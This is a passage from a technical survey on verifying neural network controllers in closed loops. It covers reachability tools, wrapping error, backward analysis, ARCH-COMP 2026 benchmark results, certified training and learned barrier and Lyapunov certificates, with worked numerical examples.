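The bounds in the preceding sections cover one pass through a network. From about 2018, researchers began applying them to whole control loops, where the network acts repeatedly. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) covers plants that move in discrete steps and follow linear equations within each of several regions. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) combines bounds on the controller's output with existing methods for enclosing the solutions of differential equations, so it can also handle plants that move in continuous time. The controllers in this work read positions, angles and speeds directly, without a camera. Like most later work, *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) over-approximates the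 reachable sets, so an enclosure that contains an unsafe state doesn't show whether the system is safe.

### One round of the loop

The controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds, and holds its command constant until the next reading. One round of the analysis covers one such interval:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the loop can be in at the moment of the reading.
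2. Bound the network's command over this set, using CROWN's linear bounds or another method.
3. Carry the states and commands through the plant's equations to the next reading. If the plant moves in continuous time, the tool must also enclose the states in between, since a vehicle can hit an obstacle between two readings.
4. Enclose the resulting states in a set of a shape the tool can handle, such as a box.
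5. Compare the enclosures with the unsafe set. If they overlap, refine the analysis or stop with "unknown". Otherwise, start the next round from the set in step 4.

Repeating this for T rounds resembles bounding one very deep network in which the controller's layers alternate with the plant's equations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, accordingly treats the controller and plant as a single computation graph. The resulting proof normally covers only those T rounds.

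### Keeping the command tied to the state

The main difficulty already appears with a single state variable. Let the plant be

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t),

so that without control x grows by half at every step. Suppose a verifier has shown that the network's command is always within 0.1 of −x. Then u = −x + e, where e lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The loop starts somewhere in [−1, 1].

A tool that passes only the range of the command to the plant finds that u lies between −1.1 and 1.1, so its upper bound on the next state is 1.5 + 1.1 = 2.6. This bound combines x = 1 with a command of 1.1, but at x = 1 the network's command lies between −1.1 and −0.9. Each further round increases the enclosure's radius from r to 2.5r + 0.1.

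A tool that keeps u as a function of x can substitute it into the plant's equation:

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) − x(t) + e = 0.5x(t) + e.

The radius now becomes 0.5r + 0.1 and tends to 0.2.

| Step | Radius, command bounded alone | Radius, command kept as a function of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 0.3 |

Both calculations start from the same correct bound on the network. A more accurate verifier would not fix the one in the middle column, because its radius would still grow from r to 2.5r if e were zero. The calculation in the right-hand column also proves safety beyond three steps. Every state in [−1, 1] moves into [−0.6, 0.6], so the state can never leave the starting interval, which is therefore an invariant set.

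The radii, including the limit of 0.2, are exact if e is a real disturbance, such as wind, that can take any value in its range at each step. They may be too large if e is only slack in the verifier's bounds. For example, if the network computes exactly −x, the true radius halves at every step and shrinks toward zero.

### How the tools describe states and commands

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues introduced Verisig in 2018. It uses the fact that a sigmoid σ satisfies dσ/dz = σ(1 − σ) to rewrite the network as a system of differential equations, so that Flow*, an existing tool for analysing plants, can analyse the network too. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods that translated networks for tools such as Flow* often had large over-approximation errors.

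Flow* describes states by Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that covers the remaining error. In the example, the states after one, two and three steps are

0.5x₀ + [−0.1, 0.1],  0.25x₀ + [−0.15, 0.15],  0.125x₀ + [−0.175, 0.175].

With x₀ between −1 and 1, these give the radii 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 from the table. The polynomial expresses each state in terms of the initial state x₀, and only the interval loses information.

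Linear bounds can preserve the link between state and command with less computation. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the state. To find the largest next value of a state variable, the method uses whichever function makes that value larger, then maximises over the set of current states. In the example, it would use u ≤ −x + 0.1 and obtain 0.6.

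CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes by allowing products of the symbols ε, so they can be curved. For instance, the points (ε, ε²) form a piece of a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope can only enclose.

| Method | Description of the states | Description of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig | Taylor models | Differential equations that reproduce each sigmoid or tanh neuron |
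| ReachNN | Taylor models | One polynomial for the whole controller, plus an error interval |
| Reach-SDP | Polytopes or ellipsoids | Quadratic conditions on the neurons, solved as a semidefinite program |
| Everett and colleagues | Norm balls or polytopes | Two linear functions of the state |
| POLAR | Taylor models | Taylor models carried through the network neuron by neuron |
| NNV | Star sets, or zonotopes for nonlinear plants | Star sets |
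| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models | Linear bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN |

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains the trade-off behind these choices. CORA, ReachNN and POLAR represent the network in the same form as the plant, which makes it easy to reason about both together but rules out the fast methods developed for networks alone. CROWN-Reach uses those fast methods but must then combine different representations of the network and the plant. Other tools, including OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, encode both plant and network as a mixed-integer linear program. These programs can be precise, but they do not scale to large networks, and the encoding requires piecewise linear functions such as ReLUs.

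### Errors that build up from step to step

With one state variable, an interval can describe the reachable set exactly. With two or more, step 4 of each round may add states that the loop cannot reach, and every later round propagates them. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

Suppose a plant rotates every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A square of possible states becomes a tilted square of the same size, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates this larger box and encloses it in another upright box. After eight steps, all states are back where they started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original square.

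Zonotopes avoid this error because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope. However, a zonotope gains vectors as the analysis proceeds, and the tool eventually has to replace it with a simpler set. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) instead enclose the states in polytopes and choose new directions for the faces at every step, based on the network's weights and activation functions. They use branch and bound to fit the faces closely. Their examples have linear plants.

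Another remedy is to express later states directly in terms of the initial ones instead of wrapping at each step. Akinwande and colleagues call this symbolic reachability, as opposed to concrete reachability, which computes a new box at every step. Their tool, CLIPPER, encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between linear ones, much as CROWN encloses a neuron, so linear bounds can pass backwards through the entire loop across many time steps. CLIPPER needs a range for each nonlinear function, just as CROWN needs l and u for each neuron, so it first runs a concrete analysis to get them. It then uses the symbolic calculation only at the steps where the concrete result doesn't prove safety.

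Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a closed-loop verification competition, after replacing each continuous-time plant with a discrete-time version. Eight of the specifications appear to hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them, while CORA proved five. Simulations indicated that the other four specifications fail, so those problems tested only whether a tool could compute the sets. CLIPPER computed them for all four and CORA for three. CORA was faster on a model of a turning car, taking 13 seconds to CLIPPER's 79, and its final sets were smaller. Akinwande and colleagues think the likely reason is that CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, which enclose the reachable states loosely when the car's heading changes.

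### Splitting the set of states

Splitting the initial set can compensate for a weak method. In the one-variable example, the tool that bounds the command alone can divide [−1, 1] into equal pieces of width w and analyse each separately. The radius after one step is then 0.6 + w, which gives the earlier 2.6 with one piece, 1.6 with two, and 0.7 with 20, close to the true 0.6.

The improvement does not last, because a piece of width w has an enclosure of width 2.5w + 0.2 after the next step. The 20 pieces start at width 0.1 and grow to 0.45 after one step and about 1.3 after two. The tool would have to keep splitting, and every extra variable multiplies the number of boxes, as with input splitting for a single network.

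Tools are therefore designed to split only where it helps. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) decides when and where to split by estimating the rate at which nearby trajectories approach each other or separate. This rate gives a bound on how far an interval enclosure can drift from the true trajectories.

CLIPPER can also split the states at a later step, which has no counterpart in open-loop verification. If it divides the possible states at step 15 in two, it starts a new concrete analysis from each half and must prove both safe. In two tests with a limit of 96 pieces, splitting at later steps as well as at the start gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, but took 15 to 25 percent longer.

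### Working backwards from danger or from the goal

Forward analysis determines where the loop can go from its initial states. Backward analysis starts from a target, such as a collision or a landing zone, and finds the states that lead there. A state can reach the target under some disturbances and miss it under others. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes states that *may* reach a set from states that *must* reach it.

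In the example x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e, let the goal be [−0.5, 0.5]. A state must reach the goal in one step if 0.5|x| + 0.1 ≤ 0.5, that is, if |x| ≤ 0.8. It may reach the goal if |x| ≤ 1.2, so when |x| is between 0.8 and 1.2 the outcome depends on e. Going back another step, every state with |x| ≤ 1.4 must be in the goal two steps later, and this includes all the initial states, [−1, 1]. If instead all x ≥ 2 are unsafe, only states with x ≥ 3.8 may be in the unsafe set one step later, and no initial state is that large.

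A tool must over-approximate the states that may reach an unsafe set, so that it leaves none out. For a goal set, it must instead under-approximate the states that are guaranteed to reach it, so that every state it includes does reach the goal.

Working backwards through a network is difficult because many states can produce the same command. If a ReLU outputs zero, its input could have been any negative number. FABRIC starts with the entire operating region, computes a box around the states that may reach the target, and repeats the calculation inside that box. The bounds on the network and plant are tighter in the smaller region, so the next box is often smaller. For a model of a rotating rigid body with six state variables, the final box was over 2,900 times smaller by volume than that of an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP. The difference is partly due to a time limit that interrupted many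 of HyBReach-MILP's calculations.

FABRIC can also run both analyses until they meet. In the example, one forward step from [−1, 1] gives [−0.6, 0.6], and one backward step from the goal gives [−0.8, 0.8]. The forward set lies inside the backward one, so the loop must reach the goal after two steps. On the small version of the turning-car problem, forward analysis alone took 1,303 seconds to show that the car reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe states. Combining 47 forward steps with three backward ones took 573 seconds in total. On an easy problem, however, the backward steps took more time than they saved, and for the rotating body they sped up the proof of avoidance but slowed down the proof of reaching the goal.

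### Inner approximations and simulations

An over-approximation bounds the true reachable set from outside, and an inner approximation, which contains only states that the loop can reach, bounds it from inside. If the inner approximation contains an unsafe state, the loop is unsafe, as Goubault and Putot point out. The distance between the inner and outer sets also limits how much the outer set can overestimate the reachable set.

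Such a set can be computed for the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x + 0.1x², with x between −1 and 1. The derivative, 0.5 + 0.2x, lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the state 0 maps to 0. By the mean-value theorem, the next state rises by 0.3 to 0.7 as x goes from 0 to 1, and falls by an amount in the same range as x goes from 0 to −1. The next state therefore stays within [−0.7, 0.7] and, because the function is continuous, takes every value in [−0.3, 0.3]. The true range is [−0.4, 0.6], which contains the inner interval and lies inside the outer one.

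The tool RINO combines a generalised version of this argument with zonotopes. It needs bounds on the derivatives of the entire loop, so it handles sigmoid and tanh networks but not ReLUs, which are not differentiable at zero. In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot (2022) report that its outer sets are about as precise as those of Verisig 2.0 and more precise than those of ReachNN*, an improved version of ReachNN. On their examples, RINO was at least ten times faster than both, even though it also computed inner sets, which the other two do not.

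Inner intervals for individual state variables do not show which combinations of values the loop can reach. Even if position and speed can each take every value from 0 to 1, the loop may be unable to reach position 1 and speed 1 together. An unsafe set that depends on both variables therefore requires an inner approximation of their joint values.

Simulation is a simpler way to find reachable states, since each run gives one per time step. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* compares its enclosures with 1,000 random trajectories, all of which stay inside. A trajectory outside would have revealed a mistake, but finding none does not prove the enclosures correct, and a very loose enclosure would pass the same test.

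Simulations are also slightly inexact, because computers round numbers and approximate the plant's motion between steps. So when CORA finds a simulated run that violates the specification, it repeats that run as a reachability analysis with a single starting state. If the enclosure confirms the violation, the counterexample is rigorous.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

The ARCH workshop on verification of continuous and hybrid systems holds an annual competition for closed-loop tools. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks. NNV did not take part, though it had in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) stress in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the competition aims to show what the tools can do, not to rank them.

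The controllers are far smaller than the networks in the open-loop competition, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table gives results and times in seconds for nine problems.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| Turning car (unicycle model) | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 |
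| Attitude of a rigid body | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67.3 | proved, 824.7 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33.4 | proved, 3,465.8 | unknown, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95.0 | no result | unknown, 7.5 |
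| Pole balanced on a cart | proved for a smaller initial set, 227.2 | unknown, 6.5 | no result |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller must bring it to a given height and keep it there within a 5-second horizon. Its initial position and velocity are uncertain by ±0.4 in each direction. CORA proved the specification about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which had to split the initial set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the uncertainty was ±0.004, which is one hundredth as wide in each of six variables, so its proof covers about one trillionth of the original volume.

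No tool in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues solved the quadrotor, not even CORA. The researchers had replaced the continuous plant with a discrete-time version and adapted CROWN-Reach to it. The closed loop behaves differently in discrete time, so a result for one version of the plant does not carry over to the other, even with the same controller.

The docking problem remains unsolved, although simulations of the spacecraft look safe. The spacecraft's speed must not exceed 0.2 + 2nd, where d is the distance to the other spacecraft and n = 0.001027. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition, and CORA's developers report that their reachable set "explodes over time". The initial set also comes close to the speed limit. At its closest corner, both position coordinates are 70 and both speeds can be 0.28, which gives a total speed of 0.396 against a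 limit of 0.403, so even a small overestimate in the early steps crosses the limit. JuliaReach proved the property for half the range of initial speeds, which lowers the highest speed in that corner to 0.198.

The cart-and-pole controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 rounds, ten times as many as the quadrotor's, and small errors have more chances to build up. CORA's proof covers only 40 percent of the initial range of each of the four variables, which is less than 3 percent of the initial set's volume.

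From 2025 to 2026, the tools improved mostly in speed. Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same proved, violated and unknown instances in both years for the returning tools. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. In the preceding years the verdicts had improved too, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) noted in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*.

### When the controller acts continuously

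Immrax follows the lower and upper corners of a box, or the faces of a polytope, as one larger system of differential equations. The table omits it because this method currently requires the controller to update its command continuously, whereas the benchmarks keep the command fixed between readings.

The difference between continuous and sampled feedback can determine whether a loop is safe. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = u and the controller computes u = −3x. With continuous feedback, x shrinks to zero. If the controller instead reads the state once a second and holds its command in between, each second takes x to x − 3x = −2x, so x changes sign and doubles in magnitude every second.

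In the competition, immrax reported a violation for the single pendulum, which the other three tools proved safe. Both results could be correct if the tools analyzed different versions of the control loop. With continuous feedback, a simulated pendulum fails to enter the required range in time, so the controller violates the specification in that version. The published results for immrax on the rigid-body problem conflict, because a table lists a violation but the accompanying text says that immrax verified the benchmark.

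### VerticalCAS: collision avoidance with a pilot in the loop

VerticalCAS is a system related to ACAS Xu that issues advisories to a pilot to climb or descend. It consists of nine ReLU networks, one for each previous advisory, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Each network's inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Every second, the network for the previous advisory scores nine possible advisories, and the system issues the highest-scoring one.

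Because an advisory is a choice from a list, a small change in the state can abruptly change the command. A tool then has to follow each possible advisory separately. CROWN-Reach avoids this by checking at each step that every state in the enclosure leads to the same advisory.

In the benchmark, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending at one of four speeds. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot may respond to most advisories with several accelerations, and the specification covers them all. The tools check only one response at a time, either the middle option or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

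| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases, and JuliaReach agrees on the four with the middle acceleration. At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with another. Even the proofs at 19.5 feet per second do not quite establish the specification, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest in one second may trigger a stronger advisory in the next, so it need not be the worst choice over ten seconds.

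The violations at the two highest speeds provide little information about the networks. The strongest acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and accelerates upward at this rate from the outset is 108.9 feet above it after one second and 99.5 feet after two, so no advisory could have prevented the violation. The violation is also not a collision, since the aircraft will not lose their horizontal separation for another 23 seconds.

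## Training networks and controllers together with their proofs

The verifiers described so far take a finished network as given. From 2018, several groups instead trained networks so that they would be easy to certify. This can work because two networks may compute the same function and still differ greatly in what a verifier can prove about them. The two-neuron network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5·ReLU(x) has a robust radius of 1 around x = 0, but interval arithmetic certifies only half of that. The network

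y = 0.5 + ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x)

gives the same output for every x from −1 upwards. On the ball of radius r, both of its ReLUs lie between 0 and r, so the interval bound is y ≥ 0.5 − 0.5r. This is the exact minimum, and it stays positive up to r = 1.

### The certified training loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. For a classifier with two classes and margin y, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−y)), which is small when y is large. Adversarial training attacks each training input and uses the loss at the perturbed input it finds. Certified training computes a sound lower bound on the margin over the whole ball and substitutes it for y. With more than two classes, it computes the loss using the lowest score that the bounds allow for the right class and the highest for every other class. In both cases,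 the resulting loss is an upper bound on the loss at every input in the ball.

At r = 0.8, both versions of the two-neuron network have a loss of 0.47 at the nominal input. Interval bounds give a certified loss of 0.85 for the original and 0.64 for the rewritten version. Training on the certified loss therefore favours the rewritten weights, even though the two networks behave identically on the ball.

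The simplest version, usually called interval bound propagation (IBP), computes the bound with intervals. Later methods combine intervals with linear bounds or attacks. The table shows each method's loss for the original two-neuron network at r = 0.8.

| Method | Margin used in the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | At the worst input found by an attack | 0.64 |
| IBP | Interval bound over the whole ball | 0.85 |
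| CROWN-IBP | Interval bounds for the hidden neurons, CROWN's linear bound for the output | 0.85 or 0.64, depending on the slope chosen |
| SABR | Interval bound over a small box that contains the attack's input | 0.68, for a box one tenth as wide as the ball |
| MTL-IBP | Weighted average of the adversarial and IBP losses | 0.70, with a weight of ¼ on IBP |

TAPS, another successor, uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. The losses of SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low loss does not prove that the network is robust. The final certificates are still sound because a separate, sound verifier checks the network after training.

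### The accuracy cost for classifiers

Papers on certified training have often compared their results with published figures obtained with different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained one convolutional architecture with each method, tuned all the methods with similar care and certified the results with the same complete verifier. For each setting, the table shows the certified method with the highest certified accuracy alongside EDAC, a strong recent adversarial method.

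| Images and l-infinity radius | Ordinary training: accuracy | Adversarial training: accuracy / under attack | Certified training: accuracy / under attack / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.6% / 99.0% | TAPS: 99.2% / 98.6% / 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 99.5% / 95.0% | TAPS: 98.6% / 94.7% / 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 89.2% / 72.4% | MTL-IBP: 78.8% / 67.7% / 64.4% |
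| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 79.0% / 42.5% | MTL-IBP: 54.3% / 36.0% / 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% / 33.2% | MTL-IBP: 36.0% / 28.5% / 27.7% |

Training a network to be certifiable lowers its accuracy by at most one percentage point on handwritten digits, but by 37 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Adversarial training alone lowers accuracy by 12 points in that CIFAR-10 setting, so about a third of the loss comes with robustness training of any kind, and the rest comes with making the network certifiable.

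In every row, the adversarially trained network is also more accurate under attack than the certified one. But the verifier tried the first ten images on each adversarially trained network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none. The true robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 could be anywhere up to 42.5 percent, while that of the certified network is between 35.4 and 36.0 percent. Certified training narrows the range in which the true robust accuracy can lie, but it probably also lowers that accuracy.

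The choice among certified training methods matters less than the original papers suggested. On MNIST at radius 0.3, published results implied that the best successor to IBP leaves 8 percent fewer images uncertified than IBP does. With equal tuning, the figure is 2.5 percent. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. When six networks were each trained with a different method at this radius, 452 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of them. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no such images, so some images seem to be intrinsically hard to certify.

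More recent networks lose somewhat less accuracy to certified training at small radii. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Ladner and colleagues report on at 2/255 has higher accuracy and certified accuracy than the certified networks in CTBENCH, though part of the difference may come from the use of a different verifier. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is almost identical in the two benchmarks.

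### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that a tighter bound can be a worse training loss, even though it is closer to the true worst case. They trained the same small digit classifier with each of five relaxations at radius 0.3 and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness separately, by how much each relaxation certifies on an ordinarily trained network, so tighter relaxations score higher.

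| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable neurons only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is always tighter than another, the best possible network for the tighter one has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best for the looser one. The problem must therefore lie in the search for good weights. Gradient descent does not find the best network for the tighter relaxation, and they offer two reasons for this.

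One is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly, as CROWN's do when the slope α of a neuron's lower line switches between 0 and 1. In their example, x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a trained weight. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN's lower bound is 1, which is exact. When w exceeds 0, the slope switches and the bound drops to w, although the true minimum is still 1 for w just above 0. The gradient on one side of the jump gives no information about the bound on the other side. Interval bounds don't have these jumps.

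The other reason is that tight bounds can depend on the weights in a complicated way. If the first layer's weights all move along a line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. In contrast, the slope u/(u − l) in Fast-Lin and CROWN is a quotient of quantities that depend on the weights, and such quotients multiply from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the analysis gives quotients of polynomials of degree at most 60,000. The actual degree may be lower, but functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

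Each of the four tighter relaxations has at least one of these defects, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. To test the jumps more directly, Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by a fixed amount, which lowered certified accuracy to 80.0 percent. They then let the amount vary between zero and that value, with jumps. This tightened the bounds, but certified accuracy fell to 57.0 percent with 1,000 jumps per unit. With one jump per unit it was 81.8 percent, so a few jumps did no harm.

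Removing the defects has been hard because changes that made a relaxation smoother often made it looser. None of the modified relaxations tested did better than IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss to make tight relaxations usable in training. However, according to Mao and colleagues, intervals remain the most effective approximation for training, and the leading methods all build on them.

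### Conditions that hold for all time

A controller is trained to satisfy a property of the closed loop. A reachable-set calculation proves safety for a fixed number of steps. A barrier or Lyapunov function can prove a property for all future steps, and the verifier only needs to check one step.

A barrier function h gives every state x a number and satisfies three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state.
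- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- If h(x(t)) ≥ 0, then h(x(t+1)) ≥ 0.

The loop starts in the invariant set of states where h(x) ≥ 0 and can never leave it, so it never becomes unsafe. For the loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e, with e between −0.1 and 0.1, the function h(x) = 1 − |x| works if the unsafe states are those with |x| above 1. When |x| is at most 1, the next state is at most 0.6 in magnitude, so h is at least 0.4 there.

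A Lyapunov function V proves that the loop settles at a chosen equilibrium x*, such as a hovering position. It resembles an energy that runs down. V is 0 at x* and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink by a fixed proportion κ at each step:

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x(t)).

With κ = 0.1, V falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to x*. The part that a verifier certifies is an under-approximation of this region.

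Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, choose a box B of states around x* and a threshold ρ. They certify all states in B with V(x) < ρ by proving that every state in B satisfies one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the certified region, or
- V shrinks as required and the next state is still in B.

The successor of a state in the certified region is then also in B and has a smaller V, so it is in the region too. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout B, including at states outside the certified region.

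The loop x(t+1) = 0.5x + 0.1x² shows the difference. Let V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.1 and B = [−6, 6]. V does not decrease everywhere in B, because the state 5 stays at 5 and 6 moves to 6.6. With ρ = 4, both conditions of Yang and colleagues are easy to check, and every start between −4 and 4 converges to 0. The true region of attraction runs from −10 to 5, but this V cannot certify all of it because its sublevel sets are symmetric intervals.

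To check the conditions, a verifier treats the controller, the plant and V as one large network and runs branch and bound over B. The states near x* are the hardest, because V is almost zero both before and after the step. In the example, the change to be bounded for x ≥ 0 is

V(x(t+1)) − 0.9·V(x(t)) = −0.4x + 0.1x²,

which must not be positive. On a small interval from 0 to a, interval arithmetic takes the largest next state and the smallest current one, and gets 0.5a + 0.1a². This is positive however small a is, so further splitting never finishes the proof. A linear bound uses x² ≤ ax and gets (−0.4 + 0.1a)x, which is at most 0 for every a up to 4. One bound therefore covers the whole range from 0 to 4, provided the verifier splits at the equilibrium. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN to favour splits there.

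### Learning from counterexamples

The controller and its certificate function can both be neural networks, trained together. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train both networks until the conditions hold at a set of sampled states.
2. Search the whole region for a state where they fail.
3. If there is one, add it to the training states and go back to step 1.
4. If a sound verifier proves that there is none, stop.

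This is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method first developed for generating programs. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls it surprising that an imprecise learner and a formal verifier work so well together, and describes FOSSIL, a tool that automates the loop for several kinds of certificate. The learner can make mistakes without weakening the final guarantee, which depends only on step 4.

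Chang, Roohi and Gao used an SMT solver to find the counterexamples in 2019. According to Yang and colleagues, such solvers perform poorly when controller, plant and Lyapunov function are combined, so this approach produced only simple controllers. Mixed-integer solvers could handle larger systems, but only with a piecewise linear approximation of the plant. Yang and colleagues search for counterexamples with a fast gradient-based attack and run α,β-CROWN only after training. They could therefore also train controllers that do not receive the full state. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from the measurements, and the proof treats the estimation error as an extra part of the state. The proof assumes that only the starting conditions are uncertain, so it does not cover sensor noise.

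### CT-BaB: training on certified bounds

Like adversarial training, training on counterexamples corrects the network at individual states but does not tighten the bounds between them. Verifying one of Yang and colleagues' drone controllers took 8.9 hours. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on the certified bounds themselves, using a method called CT-BaB.

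CT-BaB divides B into boxes and treats each box as a training example. The loss for a box is an upper bound on how badly any state in it violates the conditions, plus the worst violation that an attack finds there. After each pass through the boxes, the method halves those it could not verify, along whichever coordinate lowers the loss most. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,000 to 29 million. Another term in the loss rewards a large certified region. Without it, training could satisfy the conditions trivially by raising V to ρ or above at almost every state.

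At the end of training, between 94 and almost 100 percent of the boxes were verified. α,β-CROWN then starts from these boxes and splits the unverified ones further. The table gives verification times and the estimated volumes of the certified regions, which are comparable only within a row.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Share of B certified by CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
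| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 88% |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 34 s, 10.5 | 3.6 s, 14.0 | 39% |
| Inverted pendulum with observer | 4 | 94 s, 6.26 | 5.3 s, 12.2 | 52% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 8% |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.29 | 49 s, 54.4 | 1% |
| Planar drone with observer | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

The certified region is larger and the proof is faster in every row where both methods have results. Much of the speed comes from the boxes saved from training. Without them, the drone with an observer was still unverified after 12 hours. Training usually takes longer than it does with counterexamples. It takes up to two hours for the largest system, but the total time for that system is shorter.

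The last column, calculated from the volumes and the box sizes, falls sharply as state variables are added. Geometry explains part of the drop, since even the largest ball that fits inside a box fills only 8 percent of it in six dimensions and 1.6 percent in eight. But the certified shares for the drones are much smaller than these. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such work has been limited to systems with few state variables and that verification may fail altogether for larger ones.

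*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) responds to this limit by checking a barrier function while the system runs. It verifies the conditions only near the current state and for a limited number of steps ahead. This is much less work, but the guarantee no longer covers all future steps, and nobody knows before the system starts whether every later check will succeed.

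### Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU

In the 2026 open-loop competition, α,β-CROWN settled every question on two sets of controlled-system networks, both of which are certificate problems. LSNC-ReLU, named after Lyapunov-stable neural control, concerns stability. Cersyve concerns safety, and Kaulen and colleagues explain that a verifier must prove, over a bounded set of states, that the certified states satisfy the safety constraints and that the loop never leaves the certified states. Cersyve has nine control tasks with two to six state variables and two models for each task.

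*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) introduced the Cersyve tasks. Its certificate is a value function, which serves as h and indicates whether the system can satisfy the constraints forever from a given state. Training first fits the function to the task, then uses violations found by attacks, and finally uses violations found by a verifier.

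For one task, the researchers fitted a neural network to the motion of a robot dog and its controller together. A proof for this task covers the fitted network, so it applies to the robot only as far as the fit is accurate, which the verifier cannot check.

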